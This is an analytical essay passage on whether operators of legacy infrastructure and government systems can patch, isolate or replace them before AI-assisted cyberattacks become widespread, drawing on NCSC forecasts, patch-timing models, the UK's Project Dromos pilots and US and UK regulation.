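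The forecast would come true if criminals used AI-powered malware to lock the office computers of one hospital, because critical infrastructure includes hospitals and finance as well as electricity and water. Some headlines suggest more than this, such as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), which could make a reader think of blackouts. Ransomware has already hit hospitals and their suppliers, and attackers already use AI, so a probability above 80% is plausible, but it is not the probability of physical damage.

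An earlier NCSC forecast bears more directly on neglected systems. In June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale. On the agency's scale, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75%, so it was less sure of this forecast than of the one that made the news in November. The summary in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* omits "likely" and presents the forecast as certain.

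Horne also traced three quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. The November forecast concerns ransomware, which is mostly used by criminals who want victims able to pay. A state preparing for war has more reason than a criminal does to spend months learning how a power station works. The NCSC considers China the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, and judges it highly likely that China intends to.

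### Which protections AI weakens

Manual operation is the protection that AI weakens least. A valve that an employee turns by hand isn't on a network, and the two New Jersey utilities kept their customers supplied by operating manually. But staff have to know that something is wrong before they can take over. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a water operator in Braham discovered that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. If attackers disable the alarms and falsify the display, as happened in other attacks that year, staff could discover the problem much later.

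Manual operation also depends on having enough people. Suppose a contractor with four engineers looks after 40 small utilities. If attackers disrupt one utility a month, an engineer can be there the same morning. If they disrupt 30 in two days, most of those utilities will have to cope alone, and some may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to run the plant without its computers. AI could make such simultaneous attacks take less work without giving the attackers any new ability at a single site.

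Differences between sites protect them less than they used to. Two towns may buy controllers from different makers and program them differently, so an attack written for one can fail at the other. Adapting the attack is tedious technical work, which AI does increasingly well, and Forescout's experiment tested AI on this task. The differences hardly mattered for simple disruption even before AI.

Knowledge of the process lies somewhere in between. In the 2026 campaign, attackers copied the programs from controllers before altering them. An AI model could explain such a program, and the general engineering, to somebody who had never worked in a water plant. But the program may not show that staff replaced a valve last year, or that they leave another one half open because it sticks. Attackers who lack such details can't safely practise on the real plant. A mistake like the one that ruined Forescout's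 controller may stop the equipment and alert the staff before the attackers can do the damage they planned.

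## Whether operators can repair or shield their systems in time

The sixth premise is that operators cannot repair, replace or shield neglected systems before attackers widely use AI against them. Operators have some time because AI companies still control access to the strongest models, but probably not much. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC expects that during 2027, models anyone can download will match the hacking ability of the OpenAI models that took over AISI's hardest test network. The best downloadable model that AISI had tested, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

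### How long repairs take

Some of the few recent figures on how quickly public bodies repair weaknesses come from Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which checks about 6,000 of these bodies from the internet and alerts them to any weaknesses it finds. In February 2026 the British government reported that they were repairing serious weaknesses in their domain-name records, which direct visitors to the right website, in eight days, down from about 50. The repair time for other weaknesses had fallen from 53 days to 32.

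Other measurements show slower repairs. In its 2024 report, Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to repair half of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited. Veracode, which sells software testing, reported in 2025 that public bodies took an average of 315 days to repair half of the flaws in their own software, compared with 252 days for organisations in general.

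The British improvement is large, but it covers only weaknesses that are visible from the internet and have been reported to the operator. An average over completed repairs also excludes machines that are never repaired. A council that repairs nine machines in ten days each and never repairs the tenth still averages ten days. Verizon's later finding that organisations fully repaired only 26% of exploited flaws in 2025 is therefore more informative about neglect. All these figures predate the surge in published flaws in the summer of 2026, so repairs may take longer now.

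Attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, so even an operator that patched in eight would have been too late to stop them. But operators have good reasons not to install every patch immediately.

### The best time to install a patch

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. The update changed what CrowdStrike's software looked for rather than repairing a flaw, but a bad patch can do similar damage. David Chismon of the NCSC gives the example of a patch that takes down the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work remotely.

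Beattie and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, weighed two risks in deciding when to install a patch. The risk of installing a faulty patch falls over time, as other customers discover faults and the maker corrects them, while the risk of a break-in grows until the flaw is patched. Using the history of more than a hundred published flaws, they found that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release.

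A simplified version of their reasoning, with invented figures, shows how faster attacks change the best time to install a patch. A new patch has a 4% chance of containing a fault that would cost a council £50,000, so installing it immediately has an expected cost of £2,000. The chance of a fault falls by just under a tenth each day as other customers report problems. Waiting one day saves the council about £190, and each further day saves a little less. A break-in would cost £1 million. The council should install the patch once waiting another day would add more to the expected loss from a break-in than it would save.

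| Chance of a break-in per day | Expected loss per day of waiting | Best time to install |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | £40 | After 16 days |
| 0.012% | £120 | After 5 days |
| 0.02% | £200 | Immediately |

Tripling the daily chance of a break-in moves the best time to install the patch from day 16 to day 5, and at five times the original chance the council should not wait at all. The council may also need to patch sooner if attacks start earlier. It could safely wait 40 days if attackers left the flaw alone for that long, even at the lowest rate in the table, but should patch on day 16 if attacks started on day four.

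The NCSC now advises organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", KBY Technologies reports. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, agrees that the time to patch has shrunk to "immediately", because AI is good at working out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes. This advice makes sense for a web server under constant attack, but waiting to install a patch is useful only because other customers try it first. If everyone installs patches within hours, everyone will encounter any faults in them at the same time. Software makers can reduce this danger by releasing patches to a small share of customers first.

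An operator can also make early patching cheaper by being able to undo a faulty patch quickly. Suppose the council could restore the previous version within an hour, so that a faulty patch cost £5,000 instead of £50,000. Waiting a day would then save only £19, and the council should install the patch immediately even at the lowest rate of attack. But if a faulty patch could stop a water utility's only pump and cost £500,000, the utility should wait 39 days at the lowest rate and 23 at the highest. Shielding the pump during the wait would then matter more than shortening the wait by a few days.

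### Project Dromos

The British government has tried using AI to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. The programme, Project Dromos, began with two pilots led by the Government Cyber Unit, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026).

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes the first pilot. Staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used AI models to search code the government had already published. Experts from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. Public code, which attackers can also read, was a convenient place to start because departments had checked it before publication and could share it with AI companies after little further review.

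The teams built their own tools and compared results each week. One team passed each program through six AI agents, each of which read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, an agent rated a finding less serious after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line and whether the weakness was really exposed. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had models check whether several small weaknesses could be combined into an attack. A third turned the lessons of an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for models.

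The pilot produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage fees, or about £32 each, excluding participants' salaries. Some were critical, including a flaw that could have let an outsider run their own code on a machine that handled automated work for an important digital service. Departments already knew about some of the other weaknesses and had shielded them, so not all 407 findings were new dangers. The centre said that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting any of the 407.

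The centre did not publish a false-alarm rate, but checking for false alarms was a large part of the work. Agents produced possible findings much faster than people could confirm them, and poorly planned searches wasted money on unimportant code. The teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence, and found that the choice of model mattered less. The centre reported no case of a model acting outside its instructions. This is weak evidence that AI defenders in general are safe, because a model that reads copies of public code has fewer opportunities to do harm than one that can change a live network.

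On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the combined results of both pilots. AI had helped to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, which store programs' code and its history, across 18 departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That is an average of about 75 per department. The total probably includes the 407 from the first pilot, which would leave 945 from the second.

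It is less clear how many of the 1,352 vulnerabilities the departments have repaired, since "address" could also cover shielding a weakness or deciding that it doesn't matter. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, refers to helping "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". On 1 December the government confirmed that departments had fixed all the critical vulnerabilities, and again reported no evidence of exploitation. It has not published a breakdown by severity or department, so outsiders cannot tell how many were critical.

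The government has put £24 million into extending the programme, with particular attention to higher-risk systems. That is more than 1,800 times what the first pilot spent on using models. Much of the difference must come from the larger scale, but models are also only a small part of the cost of making a system safer. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that "finding isn't the same as fixing". If each of the 75 findings in an average department took a specialist one day to confirm and repair, the work would take 15 weeks.

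The pilots did not clear the government's public code of serious flaws. In November a researcher found more than 100, including exposed secrets and gaps in access control (Lojo, 2026, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*). *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) attributes the discovery to the security company ControlPlane. The pilots may have missed these flaws or never searched that code. Leaked logins are a particular worry because the NCSC says they are among the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers use most.

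### What a search of the code leaves out

A department can search only code that it holds, and the supplier of a closed program usually keeps the source code. The department then depends on the supplier to search the code and issue patches. If the supplier has gone out of business, there may be no one who can do either. The second pilot was due to extend the search from public code to closed systems, but the government has not reported how many closed systems it covered or whether they included old ones.

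Reviewing code also doesn't uncover mistakes in a running system's settings, such as an unchanged factory password. Finding them requires examining the live system, as AISI did with its own research platform in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Tools that scan a network from outside can find some of these mistakes, but they miss machines that respond only to connections from inside the building.

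Systems that nobody has listed are even harder to repair or shield. This is a practical problem for central government too, where GovAssure's reviewers found poor equipment records. AI could help find forgotten machines by comparing invoices, network traffic and old documents, but an operator would still need someone to follow up the results.

The pilots covered 18 departments but not most hospitals, councils and water companies. Even if the pilots succeeded completely, they would leave out many of the operators least able to search for flaws themselves.

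### Isolation and other shields

Shielding is often the fastest option, because an operator can disconnect a machine without waiting for anyone to write or test a patch. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC advises removing internet access from everything that doesn't need it. An organisation that cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system should plan to replace or remove it, and until then should assume that attackers may already be inside.

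In the earlier example of a small water utility that 100 criminal groups could attack, the yearly chance of a break-in was 63%. If disconnecting the controller left only five groups with a way to reach it, the chance would fall to about 5%. All the flaws would remain, but the operator would not need to know what they were.

Isolating a system also costs money. If an employee has to spend 45 minutes a day visiting a pump that staff used to monitor remotely, at £25 an hour, the utility pays about £6,800 a year. With a break-in costing £50,000, the fall in risk is worth about £29,000 a year, so the visits are worthwhile. They would not be if the initial chance of a break-in had been only 5%. Some systems, such as a benefits website, can't be disconnected because they exist to serve the public online.

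The NCSC suggests putting many other systems behind a VPN or a central check of users' identities. This reduces the number of people who can reach an old program, but adds a device that the operator must maintain. VPN devices are exposed to the internet and attackers often target them, so a council gains little protection for a neglected server if it neglects the VPN too.

Isolation can also fail gradually. A contractor may install a modem to avoid a long drive, or an employee may connect a laptop that has been on the internet. Such gaps are more serious because, in AISI's tests, the strongest models could take over a whole network after starting inside it. An isolated system therefore needs logins that don't work elsewhere and periodic checks that it is still isolated. Monitoring also helps while AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, but only if someone is available at all hours to respond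 to alarms.

### Replacement and translation

Replacing an old system can remove flaws that its operator could never patch, and can allow modern protections. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. But large replacements usually take years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's replacement date of December 2028 is well after the NCSC expects strong hacking models to be freely available, and many agencies have no replacement date.

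A rushed replacement can do as much harm as an attack. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, faults affected all of its branches and many customers could not use their accounts. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. A government that moved pension payments to a new system as quickly would take a similar risk with people who may have no other income.

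AI might shorten the work by translating old programs into modern languages. The American bank Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that an AI tool had examined nine million lines of its old code and saved developers about 280,000 hours. The tool mainly described in English what the code did, and developers then wrote the new version. Such descriptions are useful where the original programmers have retired. The hours saved are the bank's own estimate, which includes no measure of mistakes.

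In early tests of direct translation, reported in *Lost in Translation* (Pan et al., 2024), models translated between about 2% and 47% of programs correctly. The programs were in common languages, not COBOL. Today's models are far better at programming, so those percentages are out of date, but an agency still has to verify that a new program behaves like the old one.

An agency can check a translated program by running it and the original on past cases and comparing the results. If the agency replays a million old benefit claims, a translation error that affects one claim in 100,000 would appear about ten times, and staff would almost certainly notice it. An error that affects one in ten million would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing. This rarer error might involve an unusual combination of disability and overseas service, and it would wrongly stop somebody's payment years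 later.

Translation also preserves the old program's logic, including its mistakes. If the COBOL version lets the wrong clerk approve a payment, a faithful translation will too. Moving to a modern language can remove some kinds of memory error and makes it easier to find programmers who can maintain the code, but the code will still need maintenance.

### Legal duties and outside help

Governments can require operators to act. CISA's February 2026 directive, *Mitigating Risk From End-of-Support Edge Devices*, covers firewalls, routers, VPN equipment and similar devices on the edge of a network. These devices are obvious targets because they face the internet and because attackers who control one can often reach the machines behind it. The directive required federal civilian agencies to immediately update supported devices that were running unsupported software, and to report within three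 months which of their devices were on CISA's list of unsupported equipment.

| Step | When it is due or expected |
|---|---|
| US agencies remove unsupported edge devices on CISA's list | February 2027 |
| Open models reach hacking ability comparable to that of the Astra models | During 2027 |
| US agencies remove other unsupported edge devices | August 2027 |
| US agencies have a permanent process for tracking such devices | February 2028 |
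| The Environmental Protection Agency finishes replacing its unsupported system | December 2028 |

As of December 2026, neither deadline for removal had arrived, so it is too early to judge the directive by its results. Its design is sensible for neglected systems because it requires agencies to list their unsupported equipment and deals with that equipment as a class, so they don't have to wait for someone to discover and exploit each flaw. But the directive doesn't bind the cities, private hospitals and water utilities whose exposed devices attackers used in 2026.

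Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would strengthen existing rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and extend them to many of the companies that manage other organisations' computers. As introduced, the bill would require operators to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. Regulators could impose fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures.

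The bill was still going through the House of Lords on 12 October 2026, when Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen it against threats from AI. One idea was to have operators report near misses, which could partly correct the bias towards organisations that suffered a disaster. The bill would not cover central government departments, which the Government Cyber Action Plan is supposed to hold to a similar standard. It also sets no single deadline for patching, so a utility can delay a dangerous update, but a regulator can also accept delays that have no good reason.

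Small operators often need help making repairs more than they need another obligation to make them. In the United States, the Rural Health Transformation Program will distribute $50 billion over the five financial years from 2026, and the federal government announced the first awards to all 50 states in December 2025. States may spend part of the money on cyber security, but they may also spend it on staff, clinics and many other needs, so the total does not show how much help with security rural hospitals will receive. Since 2024 Microsoft has also offered many rural hospitals security products at a discount of up to 75%. A hospital with no security staff may still struggle to configure those products and respond to their alerts.

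Placing all these duties on operators also leaves out the companies that wrote the software. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber security official, argues in an article shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) that AI is exposing decades of flaws left by an industry that put speed of release before secure design. From December 2027, the European Union's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to supply security updates for a stated period. This should reduce how many products lose support soon after purchase, but it will do little for old equipment, such as a controller installed in 1998.

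### Who gains from AI, and when

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) sets out the case that AI helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so it can keep trying without supervision. A defender often has no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed an attack.

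An attacker also usually loses little when an attack fails, while a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that people are using. Martin reported that Chismon concluded a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and judging the others by factors such as how many systems an action affects and whether staff can reverse it.

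The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view of the near term in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). Attackers can use AI to compress research, discovery and deception into fewer steps, but installing patches and coordinating a response are harder to speed up because several teams have to agree and avoid breaking anything. In the longer term, the National Academies think AI could give defenders a fundamentally stronger position if governments and companies keep investing in it.

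Others put more weight on that longer term. Schneier regards the record number of patches in 2026 as an example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising and then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find, though he doesn't know when. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, also expects the discovery of flaws to favour defence eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches spread slowly. But he thinks AI's ability to write exploits and break into live networks will mostly help attackers.

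These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different defenders. Chismon describes people who run networks. The hope that flaws will run out rests on software makers, whose work is much better suited to AI. A maker can confirm a flaw with a working exploit, write a patch and run thousands of tests before any customer receives it. For much of this work, makers have the success signal that Chismon says defenders lack. A hospital deciding whether to install the patch during a working day does not have that signal.

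Suppose, optimistically, that a program contains 600 flaws and AI finds all of them in four years. The maker patches each flaw as soon as it is public, and nobody introduces new flaws. One operator installs each patch a month after its release, and another never installs any.

| Year | Flaws published | Average open flaws, repaired after a month | Open flaws at year's end, never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
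| 1 | 240 | 20 | 240 |
| 2 | 180 | 15 | 420 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 540 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 600 |
| 5 | 0 | About 0 | 600 |

By the fifth year, the optimists are right about the first operator, but the second still has all 600 flaws, which are now public. Whether AI eventually favours defence for a given operator therefore depends on whether the patches reach its machines.

### Operators without staff to install repairs

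An operator with no one to install patches can still get them if someone else installs them. A small council whose email runs on the software maker's servers gets each repair when the maker updates those servers. Ordinary office computers can install updates automatically. Both arrangements make the council dependent on one supplier, and the CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and London pathology incidents show that one supplier's failure can affect many customers at once. For an operator that would otherwise leave flaws unpatched for years, depending on a supplier is usually the smaller risk.

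The British government hopes to provide some of this help itself. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. In October the Chancellor announced £130 million for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). If the agents could repair systems safely, they might protect operators that cannot recruit specialists. Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and warns organisations not to wait for it.

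AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, offers a more hopeful view, that organisations which prepare now can keep an advantage over attackers. It describes how AI can help strengthen systems, detect attacks and automate the response. All three uses require preparation, such as keeping good records of equipment, and operators of neglected systems are the least likely to have done it.

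Old industrial controllers and custom government programs are the hardest cases because they rarely update themselves, and moving them to a service run by someone else may take years or be impossible. AI can help their operators understand the code and test a change, but a shield is the only protection most of these systems are likely to get before the end of 2027. Many operators could shield their systems within weeks by removing a modem, changing a password or closing a connection, so the sixth premise is too strong if it means that operators can't act in time. It is more plausible as a forecast that many small operators won't act, because nobody there knows which machines are exposed or has the job of finding out.
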